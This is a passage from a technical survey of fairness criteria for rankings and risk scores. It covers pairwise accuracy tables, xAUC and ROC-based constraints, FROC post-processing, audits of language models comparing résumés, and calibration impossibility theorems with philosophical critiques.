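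Beutel and colleagues also measured how often the model ranked the subgroup's item first in mixed pairs, regardless of which item the user clicked. The original model did so about as often as users clicked the subgroup's item, which was usually less than half the time. Matching the click rate in this way can still disadvantage users who want the subgroup's items. Suppose users click the subgroup's item in 40% of mixed pairs, and a model ranks it first in a random 40%. Clicked subgroup items are then ranked first 40% of the time and other clicked items 60% of the time, or 50% more often. Without better predictions of who wants what, the model can close this gap only by ranking the subgroup's item first more often than users choose it. The penalised model did this, and Beutel and colleagues considered it a reasonable trade-off.

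### A table of accuracies for many groups

Beutel and colleagues compared two groups and used clicks as labels. Narasimhan and colleagues extended the approach to any number of groups, *K*, and to any label that puts items in order, such as a rating or a price. For groups *i* and *j*, they define

A(*i* > *j*) = P(the better item scores higher | the better item is from *i* and the worse one from *j*),

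where both items belong to the same query. With two groups, clicks or other yes-or-no labels and a single list, the entries with different groups are the two xAUCs, apart from the treatment of ties.

The *K*² accuracies form a table. In the paper's example, a system ranks restaurants for students who prefer cheap ones, so the cheaper restaurant in each pair is the better item. Each row gives the cuisine of the cheaper restaurant, and each column gives the cuisine of the more expensive one. The averages weight each entry by its number of pairs.

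| Cheap restaurant | Expensive French | Expensive Mexican | Expensive Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Mexican | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Pairwise equal opportunity requires all nine accuracies to be equal, but here they range from 0.55 to 0.76. Unlike equal opportunity for yes-or-no decisions, the pairwise criterion has no stricter "equalised odds" version, because ranking a better item above a worse one is the same event as ranking the worse one below the better. An analyst can loosen the requirement by allowing a difference of, for example, 0.1, or by asking only that the lowest accuracy be as high as possible.

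The other criteria each use only part of the table. Within-group equal accuracy compares the diagonal entries (0.76, 0.62 and 0.56) and suits the cases discussed earlier of separate lists and unreliable cross-group labels. Cross-group equal opportunity compares the six off-diagonal entries and suits a single list in which the groups compete and the labels allow comparison between them.

Marginal equal opportunity requires only that the row averages be equal. This helps when no model can equalise every entry or when data are scarce, since ten groups have 100 accuracies but only ten row averages. But the averages can mislead. French restaurants have the highest row average, 0.70, yet a cheap French restaurant ranks below an expensive Chinese one in 44% of pairs, while a cheap Chinese restaurant ranks below an expensive French one in 38%. The column averages show that cheap restaurants outrank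 expensive Chinese ones only 56% of the time, so the model overrates expensive Chinese restaurants even though the row average for cheap Chinese restaurants is low.

When groups want accurate scores and have no reason to prefer high ones, Narasimhan and colleagues suggest adding each group's row average to its column average and equalising the sums across groups.

### Criteria that leave out the labels

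Pairwise statistical parity uses the same pairs of groups but ignores which item is better. It requires an item from *i* to outscore an item from *j* as often as the reverse, so a French restaurant would outrank a Mexican one half the time, whatever their prices. Narasimhan and colleagues recommend it when the groups are too different to compare or when raters aren't competent to compare them.

If the labels are good, pairwise statistical parity can penalise a correct ranking. Suppose 70% of French restaurants and 30% of Mexican restaurants are cheap. A perfect ranking by cheapness puts the French restaurant first in 49% of mixed pairs and the Mexican one first in 9%, with ties in the rest. In *Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression*, Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues (2022) prove that a perfect predictor always satisfies pairwise equal opportunity but may fail pairwise statistical parity.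 They also note that a model that gives every item the same label satisfies both, so satisfying either criterion doesn't show that a model is useful.

Kleindessner and colleagues study predictions in ordered categories, such as a car's quality on a scale from one to ten. They argue that sellers on a marketplace would care more about whether their cars unjustly lose comparisons to other sellers' cars than about whether a car of quality three is equally likely to be rated seven whoever sells it. This argument supports pairwise equal opportunity over equalised odds.

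Equalised odds guarantees pairwise equal opportunity when there are two quality categories, but not when there are more, because some pairs are then easier to order than others. If one seller's cars are all rated one or three and another's are all rated one or two, the first seller's car is better by one or two points whenever it is the better of a pair, while the second seller's is better by only one. Even a model that treats cars of the same quality identically will probably order pairs more accurately when the first seller's car is the better one.

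### Attributes that vary continuously

Age, income and height don't divide people into natural groups. For such attributes, Narasimhan and colleagues require a ranking to be equally accurate on pairs where the better item has the higher value of the attribute and pairs where it has the lower value. For example, an older job applicant who is better qualified than a younger one should rank higher as often as a younger applicant who is better qualified than an older one.

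Comparing pairs by which person is older avoids arbitrary age bands but ignores the size of the age difference, so a pair aged 29 and 31 counts as much as a pair aged 25 and 60. It can also miss a bias against the middle of the range. If a model underrates 40-year-olds relative to both 25-year-olds and 60-year-olds, the errors can offset each other.

Narasimhan and colleagues trained some models only for accuracy and others to reduce gaps in accuracy between groups. The models trained only for accuracy had gaps of very different sizes. One ranked 1,994 American communities, with a high crime rate as the positive outcome. Its AUC was 0.93, but its accuracy at ordering pairs differed by 0.18 depending on whether the higher-crime community had the larger or smaller percentage of Black residents. Another model, which ranked comments from Wikipedia discussions by toxicity, had an AUC of 0.97 and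 a cross-group gap of 0.10. It too often ranked harmless comments containing "gay" above toxic comments without the word. This reproduced Jigsaw's finding with a different model and real comments. In this data, 55% of comments containing the word were toxic, compared with 9% of those without it.

The largest gap, 0.96, came from a search for experts on technical topics, with the experts as positives. The model used gender as a strong predictor of expertise and often ranked women above men regardless of which was the expert. A gap of 0.96 means that cross-group accuracy was at least 0.96 in one direction and at most 0.04 in the other. The overall AUC was 0.53, so in this case the ordinary measure would also have revealed a problem.

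### Language models comparing résumés

A language model can rank job applicants without giving them scores. An employer shows it two résumés at a time, asks which candidate is better, and sorts the applicants by the answers. The table of accuracies still applies, as long as someone knows which candidate should win each comparison.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés for which the correct answer is known. From 186 job advertisements they generated résumés with exactly the required qualifications, then made better versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications and worse versions by removing one to three required ones. Names, awards or memberships signalled whether the candidate was a Black or white man or woman. Nine language models from 2024 and 2025, since superseded, compared the résumés, which were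 presented in random order, and could decline to choose.

Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs on average. When the candidates differed by a single qualification, accuracy ranged from 44% for Llama 3.3 70B to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4, depending partly on which model wrote the résumés. Castleman and colleagues count a refusal to choose as an error, and refusals made up 94% of Llama 3.3 70B's errors. If refusals counted as half correct, as ties do in the AUC, its 44% accuracy would rise to about 70%.

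For candidates from different groups, they report "over-assessment", which is one minus the cross-group accuracy and is attributed to the weaker candidate's group. The rates were similar across race and gender, although models over-assessed white men less often than others, according to an appendix. The difference was clearer when the candidates were equally qualified and the models should have declined to choose. When the résumés stated race or gender explicitly, for example through an award, the models wrongly preferred a white man in 14% of pairs and candidates from the other groups in 24% on average. Pairwise accuracies omit these pairs because neither candidate is better, but the average equality gap would include them because it compares cases with the same label.

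Allowing ties can change such results completely. In another audit of nine models, *Beyond the Name* (2026), seven declared ties in at least 94% of pairs when the instructions allowed it. When the models had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first. One comparison with an Anglo candidate then produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but this disparity disappeared when the models could declare ties.

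## Equality along the whole ROC curve

The pairwise criteria all compare areas under curves, because the share of correctly ordered pairs is an area. Vogel and colleagues considered a lender that has to choose a score before it knows its threshold, and asked whether equal areas would protect its applicants. They showed that the area criteria form one family, found a weakness shared by all of them, and proposed comparing the groups at chosen points on the curves instead.

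### Five differences

Two groups have four score distributions, one each for their positives and negatives, which form six pairs. One comparison is between the groups' negatives, another is between their positives, and the other four are the within-group and cross-group AUCs. Vogel and colleagues build five differences from these six comparisons, and all five are zero when the groups have the same score distributions. The last column gives the differences for the ten loan applicants.

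| Difference | Definition | Ten applicants |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | P(a negative from *b* outscores a negative from *a*) − ½ | 0.50 |
| C₂ | ½ − P(a positive from *b* outscores a positive from *a*) | −0.33 |
| C₃ | AUC(*a*) − xAUC(*b*, *a*) | −0.17 |
| C₄ | xAUC(*b*, *a*) − xAUC(*a*, *b*) | 0.75 |
| C₅ | xAUC(*a*, *b*) − AUC(*b*) | −0.50 |

Each of the earlier criteria requires some weighted sum of these differences to be zero:

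- Equal within-group AUCs: C₃ + C₄ + C₅ = 0.
- Equal xAUCs: C₄ = 0.
- BNSP equality: *n*ₐC₃ + *n*_bC₅ = 0, where *n*ₐ and *n*_b are the groups' shares of all negatives.
- BPSN equality: *p*ₐC₃ + C₄ + *p*_bC₅ = 0, where *p*ₐ and *p*_b are their shares of all positives.
- An average equality gap of zero: C₂ = 0 for positives and C₁ = 0 for negatives.

In the first sum, the large C₄ nearly cancels against C₃ and C₅, which is why the applicants' within-group AUCs differ by only 0.08 when their xAUCs differ by 0.75. BNSP and BPSN mean something slightly different here than they did at Jigsaw. Vogel and colleagues compare each group's positives, or its negatives, with everyone in the opposite class, so these two criteria equalise Kallus and Zhou's balanced xAUCs.

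Some equations between two AUCs are not fairness criteria. Suppose a regulator required *a*'s repayers to outrank *b*'s defaulters as often as *b*'s repayers outrank *a*'s repayers. If the groups had identical score distributions, *b*'s repayers would outrank *a*'s half the time, so only a score no better than random could comply. Vogel and colleagues prove that an equation between AUCs always holds for groups with identical score distributions exactly when it can be written as a weighted sum of the five differences set to zero.

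Their theorem comes with a quick test for an equation. Each side is the AUC between a pool of people who should rank lower and a pool who should rank higher, and each pool can mix the four distributions in any proportions. Let negatives make up a share *u* of the lower pool and *v* of the higher one. If the groups are alike and the score's AUC is *A*, the AUC between the pools is ½ + (*u* − *v*)(*A* − ½). The two sides therefore agree for every *A* only if *u* − *v* is the same on both. The regulator's equation fails this test because *u* − *v* is 1 on one side and 0 on the other.

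### Two curves with the same area

Criteria that compare only the areas under ROC curves can miss differences between groups, because curves with different shapes can have the same area. If two continuous ROC curves have equal areas, the difference between their heights averages zero, so they must meet somewhere between the ends. Equal areas guarantee only that the curves meet at one or more such points, and the criterion does not specify where.

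Under BNSP equality, both groups' ROC curves have the false positive rate of the whole population on the horizontal axis. The point where they meet therefore corresponds to the same threshold for both groups, and their true positive rates are equal at that threshold. BPSN equality similarly guarantees equal false positive rates at some threshold. When within-group AUCs are equal, the point where the curves meet may correspond to a different threshold in each group.

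Equal xAUCs guarantee even less. In the earlier bell-curve example, both xAUCs are 0.86, but *b* has a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate than *a* at every threshold.

Vogel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank whose score satisfies BNSP equality, where the positives are creditworthy applicants. Defaulters' scores have the same distribution in both groups, but creditworthy applicants' scores don't. In group *a*, most creditworthy applicants have very high scores and a few have low ones, while in *b* their scores are spread over the upper half of the scale. The shares below are invented, but they reproduce the error rates in the example.

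| Score | Defaulters, either group | Creditworthy, *a* | Creditworthy, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.85 | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| 0.72 to 0.85 | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| 0.50 to 0.72 | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Below 0.50 | 50% | 10% | 0% |

If two people in the same band count as tied, a creditworthy applicant ranks above a defaulter 83.5% of the time, whichever group the applicant comes from. But a cautious bank that lends only to applicants with scores above 0.85 rejects 30% of *a*'s creditworthy applicants and 60% of *b*'s. The two rates are equal only at a threshold of 0.72, where the bank rejects 20% of the creditworthy applicants in each group. At that threshold it also lends to a quarter of the defaulters, which it may not be able to afford.

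The areas are equal because they include thresholds the bank would never use. At thresholds below 0.72, *b* has the higher true positive rate, by 5 percentage points on average. Above 0.72, *a* has the higher rate, by 15 points on average. Three quarters of the defaulters score below 0.72, so *b*'s small advantage gets three times the weight of *a*'s large one and cancels it.

The other criteria based on comparing positives with negatives don't detect the problem either. Defaulters' scores are the same in both groups, so all four within-group and cross-group AUCs are 0.835. The average equality gap would reveal the problem, since *a*'s creditworthy applicants outrank *b*'s in 61% of pairs. But it can fail too, as in the earlier example of toxic comments with unequal spreads, where all five differences are zero although the groups' error rates differ at a threshold of 0.75.

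### Constraints at chosen points

Vogel and colleagues instead check separation at selected points. Δ₊(α) is defined at the threshold that a share α of *a*'s positives exceed. It equals the share of *b*'s positives who exceed that threshold, minus α. Δ₋(α) is the same quantity for negatives. A pointwise ROC constraint requires one of these to be zero, or close to it, at a chosen α.

In the credit example, 70% of *a*'s creditworthy applicants and 40% of *b*'s score above 0.85, so Δ₊(0.7) = −0.3. At α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.72 and the difference is zero. The bank wants to lend only at high scores, so it needs Δ₊ to be small from α = 0 up to the highest true positive rate it expects to use. Vogel and colleagues suggest spacing the constraints evenly over that range. The bank can choose the upper limit from the performance of a score trained without constraints.

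A few points can control a whole interval if the scores are spread smoothly. Suppose that the highest density in any of the four distributions is at most *k* times the lowest. When α rises by 0.01, the share of *b*'s positives above the threshold rises by no more than 0.01*k*, so Δ₊ changes by no more than 0.01(1 + *k*). Between two constraints a distance *d* apart, every α is within *d*/2 of one of them. If the differences at the constraints are at most ε, then everywhere between them

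|Δ(α)| ≤ ε + (1 + *k*)*d*/2.

With *k* = 2, ε = 0.01 and constraints every 0.05, no difference exceeds 0.085. With constraints every 0.125, as in the experiments below, the limit is about 0.20. The guarantee fails for scores with many ties or ranges that contain no scores. In the credit example, none of *b*'s creditworthy applicants scores below 0.5, so the lowest density is zero and no finite *k* exists.

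Imposing the constraints at every α, for both positives and negatives, would amount to separation and make all five differences zero. Vogel and colleagues reject this as a general goal because it often makes the ranking much worse. Separation makes the four within-group and cross-group AUCs equal, so the score can't rank people within or across groups any better than it ranks members of the group that is hardest to rank.

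In the earlier example of two groups whose disease risks are spread differently, no score can have an AUC above 0.60 in group *b*. If the groups are equally large, ranking everyone by true risk gives an overall AUC of 0.825, but under separation the overall AUC is at most 0.60. If doctors knew nothing that distinguished *b*'s members from one another, the overall AUC under separation would be 0.50, and the ranking would be useless for *a* as well.

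Even one constraint can lower the AUC considerably if the model is too simple. In one of Vogel and colleagues' simulations, each person is a point on a plane. The point's direction from the origin determines the person's risk, and its distance determines the group. The best linear score had nearly equal within-group AUCs, but 75% of one group's negatives scored above a threshold that only 37% of the other group's exceeded. Removing that difference lowered the AUC from 0.80 to 0.75. The loss came from allowing only linear scores, since a score based on the angle would have ranked people as well as possible and satisfied separation.

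### What the constraints cost on real data

Vogel and colleagues trained small neural networks on public data sets in three ways. The first networks maximised only the AUC. The second also had a penalty for violating an area criterion, and the third had a penalty on Δ₊ and Δ₋ at α = 1/8 and α = 1/4. On COMPAS, where the positives are reoffenders and a false positive harms the defendant, the area criterion was BPSN equality between African-American defendants and everyone else. On Adult, where the positives are high earners, it was xAUC equality between men and women. On Bank, where the positives are clients who subscribed to a term deposit, it was xAUC equality between clients aged 25 to 60 and all others. The table gives the gaps for people who weren't in the training data.

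| Data | Penalty | AUC | Gap in the area criterion | Δ₋(1/4) | Δ₊(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | none | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS | area | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS | points | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Adult | none | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Adult | area | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Adult | points | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Bank | none | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
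| Bank | area | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Bank | points | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Without a penalty, 57% of African-American non-reoffenders in COMPAS scored above the threshold that 25% of other non-reoffenders exceeded. Either penalty almost removed this difference and lowered the AUC by only 0.01 or 0.02. With about 1,900 people in the test set, a difference of 0.01 is within the sampling error of a single AUC. The COMPAS results therefore give little reason to prefer pointwise constraints to an area criterion. The unpenalised gaps between groups were similar among reoffenders and non-reoffenders, so the main problem may have been a general shift in one group's scores, which either method can correct.

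The Adult results support the objection to area-based criteria much more strongly. The area penalty cut the xAUC gap from 0.16 to 0.02, partly because two disparities now offset each other. Low-earning men still outranked low-earning women, and high-earning women now outranked high-earning men, with a larger gap at α = 1/4 than before. The pointwise penalty nearly removed both disparities at that point, but it lowered AUC by 0.04, twice as much as the area penalty did.

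On Bank, both penalties widened the gap among subscribers at α = 1/4, from 0.04 without a penalty to 0.37 with the area penalty and 0.21 with the pointwise one. Vogel and colleagues say the pointwise penalty equalised the groups' distributions at high scores, but the gap of 0.21 they report contradicts this. On a fourth data set, German credit, both penalties lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.75, but the test set had only 300 people.

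Vogel and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to obtain interesting trade-offs, so the losses aren't the smallest possible for a given level of fairness. The method penalises departures from equalised odds only at the strictest thresholds. For positives, the constraints stop at α = 1/4, where only a quarter of high earners exceed the threshold. Most high earners exceed a threshold that a quarter of low earners exceed, so training doesn't control the difference in true positive rates there.

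### Randomising the decisions of a trained model

An organisation that can't retrain its model can adjust the decisions instead. In *FROC*, Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2024) proposed a method for this and a criterion called ε-equalised ROC. As they explain it, at every threshold the difference between the groups' true positive rates plus the difference between their false positive rates must be at most ε. With ε = 0, this is separation.

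FROC leaves the lower group's ROC curve unchanged and moves the higher group's curve towards it. At each of many thresholds, the points that satisfy the criterion form a diamond around the lower group's point. If the higher curve crosses the edge of the diamond, the algorithm moves the higher group's point along that curve to the crossing, which is like giving that group a different threshold. Otherwise, it moves the point to the top or left corner of the diamond, whichever loses less area.

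Reaching a corner below the curve requires a lottery. Suppose both groups have a false positive rate of 0.2, but the true positive rate is 0.8 in the higher group and 0.6 in the lower one, with ε = 0.05. The top corner has a true positive rate of 0.65. To reach it, a bank can follow the model for a random three quarters of the higher group's applicants and give each of the rest a 20% chance of a loan, regardless of score. The false positive rate stays at 0.2, and the true positive rate becomes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Of every 100 creditworthy applicants in the higher group, 15 fewer get loans, and nobody in the lower group gains one.

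Vummintala and colleagues prove that their method loses as little AUC as possible under certain conditions on the ROC curves. In tests on Adult, COMPAS and a set of celebrity photographs, the method lowered accuracy by at most 2%. Depending on the model and data, giving up 1% of accuracy improved the ratio of the groups' selection rates by 3% to 7% on Adult and COMPAS. The groups' curves were already close on the photographs, so the method changed little there. The researchers looked for the most accurate threshold, so these figures don't measure the loss at stricter or more lenient thresholds.

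For a logistic regression on Adult, they report a maximum difference of 0.08 between the curves for men and women, and an accuracy loss below 0.1% at ε = 0.05. But it is unclear what the 0.08 measures, because on the same data Vogel and colleagues' unpenalised network had a gap of 0.36 in false positive rates at a single threshold. The difference between the models probably doesn't explain such a large discrepancy. The 0.08 may be the vertical distance between the curves at the same false positive rate, which is how the paper's formal definition reads. A criterion based on that distance would, like ABROCA, miss a constant shift in one group's scores.

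FROC also assumes that one group's curve lies above the other's wherever it matters. Vummintala and colleagues observed crossings only where the false positive rate was at most 0.2 or the true positive rate at least 0.5, and they say practitioners don't typically work there. But the cautious bank does, because its threshold of 0.85 gives a false positive rate of 0.1. If the curves cross repeatedly, FROC can still produce decisions that meet the criterion, but the proof that it loses the least AUC no longer applies.

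### Many thresholds instead of one

The pointwise approach applies threshold-based fairness at many thresholds. At each threshold, Δ₊(α) is the difference between the groups' true positive rates, and Δ₋(α) is the difference between their false positive rates. The approach differs only in that the analyst picks the threshold by the share of people above it instead of by a score. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (Chen and Wu, 2020) explicitly defines its goal as equalised odds at any threshold, which it pursues by equalising the distributions of risk scores.

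*Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) maximises the AUC on the Adult and COMPAS datasets while limiting the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates at seven thresholds. This gives 14 constraints, each with a tolerance of 0.005. The paper's algorithm reached a higher AUC in training than earlier ones, with similar violations of the constraints.

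The case against thresholds therefore applies to relying on a single threshold that the decision-maker may not use, but not to error rates in general. Even a decision about amounts can consist of several threshold decisions. If a bank raises a borrower's credit limit from zero by $1,000 at each of the scores 60, 70 and 80, the average limit among people who would repay is $1,000 times the sum of the three true positive rates. If two groups have equal true positive rates at all three scores, their average limits among people who would repay are also equal.

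Recommendation systems still need pairwise comparisons because their items compete only within a query. For other scores, an area criterion saves the analyst from choosing a range of thresholds, but it doesn't weight all thresholds equally. BNSP equality weights them by how many negatives score near them, which in the credit example gave three quarters of the weight to thresholds that were too low for the bank. If a bank can say which thresholds it might use, it can set its constraints at those thresholds. Otherwise, it must either impose separation despite its drawbacks or accept weights that depend on where defaulters happen to score.

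## Calibration, base rates and what a ranking gap shows

In one of the earlier loan examples, the xAUCs were 0.92 and 0.48 because every member of one group scored a point higher than equally risky members of the other. Giving the same score to everyone with the same chance of repaying would have closed that gap. But a gap of the same size can appear even when equally risky people already get the same score, and researchers disagree about whether such a gap is unfair or only shows that the groups differ in risk.

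### A gap in a calibrated score

In this hypothetical example, a score for defendants has only two values, 0.2 and 0.8, and a high score can lead to detention. Positives are defendants whom police arrest again. The score is calibrated within each of two groups of 100 defendants.

| Group | Score | Defendants | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| *a* | 0.2 | 80 | 16 | 64 |
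| *b* | 0.8 | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| *b* | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The base rates are 0.32 in *a* and 0.68 in *b*, and the within-group AUC is 0.72 in both. But half of *a*'s positives and half of *b*'s negatives score 0.8. The score doesn't separate these two sets of people, so xAUC(*a*, *b*) = 0.50. In the other direction, 94% of *b*'s positives score 0.8 and 94% of *a*'s negatives score 0.2, so xAUC(*b*, *a*) = 0.94. The gap of −0.44 disadvantages *b*, whose negatives rank as high as *a*'s positives.

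Error rates at a threshold of 0.5 also show this disparity. The false positive rate is 6% in *a* and 50% in *b*, and the true positive rate is 50% in *a* and 94% in *b*. Because there are only two possible scores, a threshold can divide people in only one way, so xAUC adds no information here. The xAUC gap is the average of the differences (*a* minus *b*) in the two rates, and both differences are −0.44.

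When a score equals each person's true risk, its xAUCs depend only on how risk is distributed in the two groups. If *p* is the risk of a random member of *a* and *q* that of a random member of *b*, then

xAUC(*a*, *b*) = E[*p*(1 − *q*)*w*] / (πₐ(1 − π_b)),

where E is the average over all such pairs, πₐ and π_b are the base rates, and *w* is 1 if *p* is larger, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. As with the within-group AUC, an analyst can check for miscalibration by comparing the figure that the predicted risks imply with the observed one.

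### The impossibility results

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns average scores, and a short calculation explains it. Let *x* be the average score of a group's positives and *y* that of its negatives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate π, so

π*x* + (1 − π)*y* = π, and therefore *y* / (1 − *x*) = π / (1 − π).

Two groups with the same *x* and the same *y* must have the same base rate, unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0). In the two-score example, the positives average 0.50 in *a* and 0.76 in *b*, and the negatives average 0.24 in *a* and 0.50 in *b*. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

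Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for decisions at a threshold. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of people above the threshold who are positives. The false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) are then tied together:

FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If π is a group's base rate, true positives make up a share π(1 − FNR) of the group. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group that are false positives. Dividing that by the share of negatives, 1 − π, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, except in extreme cases such as a PPV of 1.

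In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, according to police records. Because these rates differed and Northpointe's tool had roughly equal PPVs for the two groups, its error rates had to differ. Chouldechova calculated that to bring the Black defendants' false positive rate down to the white defendants', while holding the PPV at the white defendants' value of 0.59, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, compared with the 28% it actually missed.

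Philosophers have looked for conditions weaker than calibration that are compatible with equalised odds. One is base rate tracking, which requires only that the difference between the groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, showed that this condition still conflicts with equalised odds. Suppose that in both groups the average score is *x* for people with the outcome and *y* for people without it. The groups' average scores then differ by the difference in base rates times (*x* − *y*), so if the base rates differ, base rate tracking holds only when *x* − *y* is 1. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) proposed another weaker form of calibration, called Spanning, which is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases.

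### Whether the results reach xAUC

Neither theorem applies directly to xAUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a score predicts group *b* perfectly, giving each member 0 or 1, while the scores in group *a* are calibrated and lie strictly between 0 and 1. Every positive in *a* then scores above *b*'s negatives, which are at 0, and every positive in *b*, at 1, scores above *a*'s negatives. Both xAUCs are therefore 1 whatever the base rates, even if the score ranks *a*'s own members no better than chance.

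The xAUCs can be equal without perfect prediction. If half of group *b* scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9, while everyone in group *a* scores in between, both xAUCs are 0.90. Group *a* can then have any base rate between 0.1 and 0.9.

In these two examples, *b* occupies both ends of the scale and *a* the middle. It is probably more common for one group's share of people to rise steadily with the score, and then a calibrated score always has a gap. Suppose *b*'s share rises. Because a given score means the same risk in both groups, *b*'s share also rises among positives and among negatives taken separately. So *b*'s positives tend to outscore *a*'s positives, *b*'s negatives tend to outscore *a*'s negatives, and

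xAUC(*b*, *a*) > AUC(*a*) > xAUC(*a*, *b*).

In the two-score example, these are 0.94, 0.72 and 0.50. COMPAS scores probably come close to this pattern. Chouldechova found that Black defendants' average score was 0.6 standard deviations above white defendants', and the tool was approximately calibrated by race. The gap Kallus and Zhou measured on these data also came from a model they describe as calibrated within each group.

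Calibrated scores can also have equal error rates across two groups at a shared threshold. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) gives the exact conditions under which this is possible. Its algorithm searches for the most accurate score that meets both criteria, and on COMPAS it eliminated the error rate disparities while keeping calibration.

An invented example with two groups and calibrated scores illustrates this. In *a* the base rate is 1/3, and the scores are 2/3 for 40% of people and 1/9 for the rest. In *b* the base rate is 2/3, and the scores are 8/9 for 60% and 1/3 for the rest. At a threshold of 0.5, both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. The PPV is 2/3 in *a* and 8/9 in *b*, so the example is consistent with Chouldechova's result. Within-group AUC is 0.80 in both, but xAUC(*a*, *b*) is 0.64 and xAUC(*b*, *a*)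 is 0.96. A score can therefore have an xAUC gap of 0.32 even if it is calibrated, has equal within-group AUCs and satisfies equalised odds at the audited threshold.

### The argument that gaps reflect risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that differences in error rates reflect how risk is distributed more than how fair decisions are. Suppose a judge detains every defendant whose risk is at least 25%. The judge holds both groups to one standard, because the least risky person detained, who is at the margin of the decision, is about equally risky in each group. A false positive rate also depends on people far above and below the margin, so it can differ between groups even when the standard doesn't. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel apply it to every measure computed from a confusion matrix and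 to within-group AUC. The objection also covers a calibrated score's xAUCs, since they too follow from the risk distributions.

They illustrate the harm of ignoring it with a model of violent rearrest built from the COMPAS data, in which the base rates are 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. If 25% is the right threshold for everyone, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (The paper prints these thresholds the other way round, but its discussion of who is harmed makes the intended order clear.) A judge would then detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants who pose a higher risk. Where most victims of violence live in the offender's own community, Black communities would also suffer from the extra crime.

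Equal error rates don't guarantee that a risk score is informative. Corbett-Davies and Goel lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants by giving a mix of low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. By the time the error rates were equal, the AUC among Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57.

A group's error rate can also improve when its treatment gets worse. In another of their examples, prosecutors start enforcing minor drug laws mainly against Black people. If the new defendants are unlikely to commit violence, the false positive rate for Black defendants falls because its denominator grows. The same can happen with the xAUC gap. If we add 32 people to group *b* in the two-score example, all of whom score 0 and are not rearrested, xAUC(*a*, *b*) rises from 0.50 to 0.75 even though nobody else's score changes.

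Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses an imaginary population to try to separate the moral question from the disputed facts of criminal justice. Each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reports the chance on the label as the person's score. The positives are the people whose coins land heads. Room A has 12 people with a score of 0.75 and 8 with 0.125, while room B has 10 with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4.

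The base rate is one half in both rooms, but the algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden lists, including equal error rates and equal PPVs. It satisfies only calibration within groups. xAUC, which isn't on the list, also differs in this example. It is 0.90 for room A's positives against room B's negatives, and 0.70 for room B's positives against room A's negatives. The algorithm ignores rooms and couldn't predict any better, so Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair and that none of the violated criteria is necessary for fairness. Violating them may still be evidence of unfairness, for example by suggesting that an algorithm relies on proxies for group membership.

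Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, asks what complaint unequal error rates could give a person. A teacher grades two sections of a course, and in each section 80% of the papers that receive a B deserve one. In section 1, 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A receive a B, which is a false positive rate of 10% if a B counts as the positive. In section 2, 4 of the 10 papers that deserve an A receive a B, a rate of 40%. A student in section 2 who wrongly received a B can complain about the mistake. But the teacher would have given the same paper the same grade in section 1, so the student has no reason to prefer that section. Long concludes that the unequal rates give nobody a complaint of unfairness.

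The same reasoning applies to a defendant in group *b* who scores 0.8 and is never rearrested. Any member of group *a* with the same evidence would also score 0.8.

The two-score example also shows that removing the gap can require a court to rank lower-risk people above higher-risk people. If the court breaks every tie in favour of *b*, so that *a*'s members rank as riskier than *b*'s members with the same score, the xAUCs become 0.75 and 0.89, leaving a gap of 0.14. To close that gap, the court would have to rank some people with a 20% risk above others with an 80% risk.

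### The argument for equal risks of misranking

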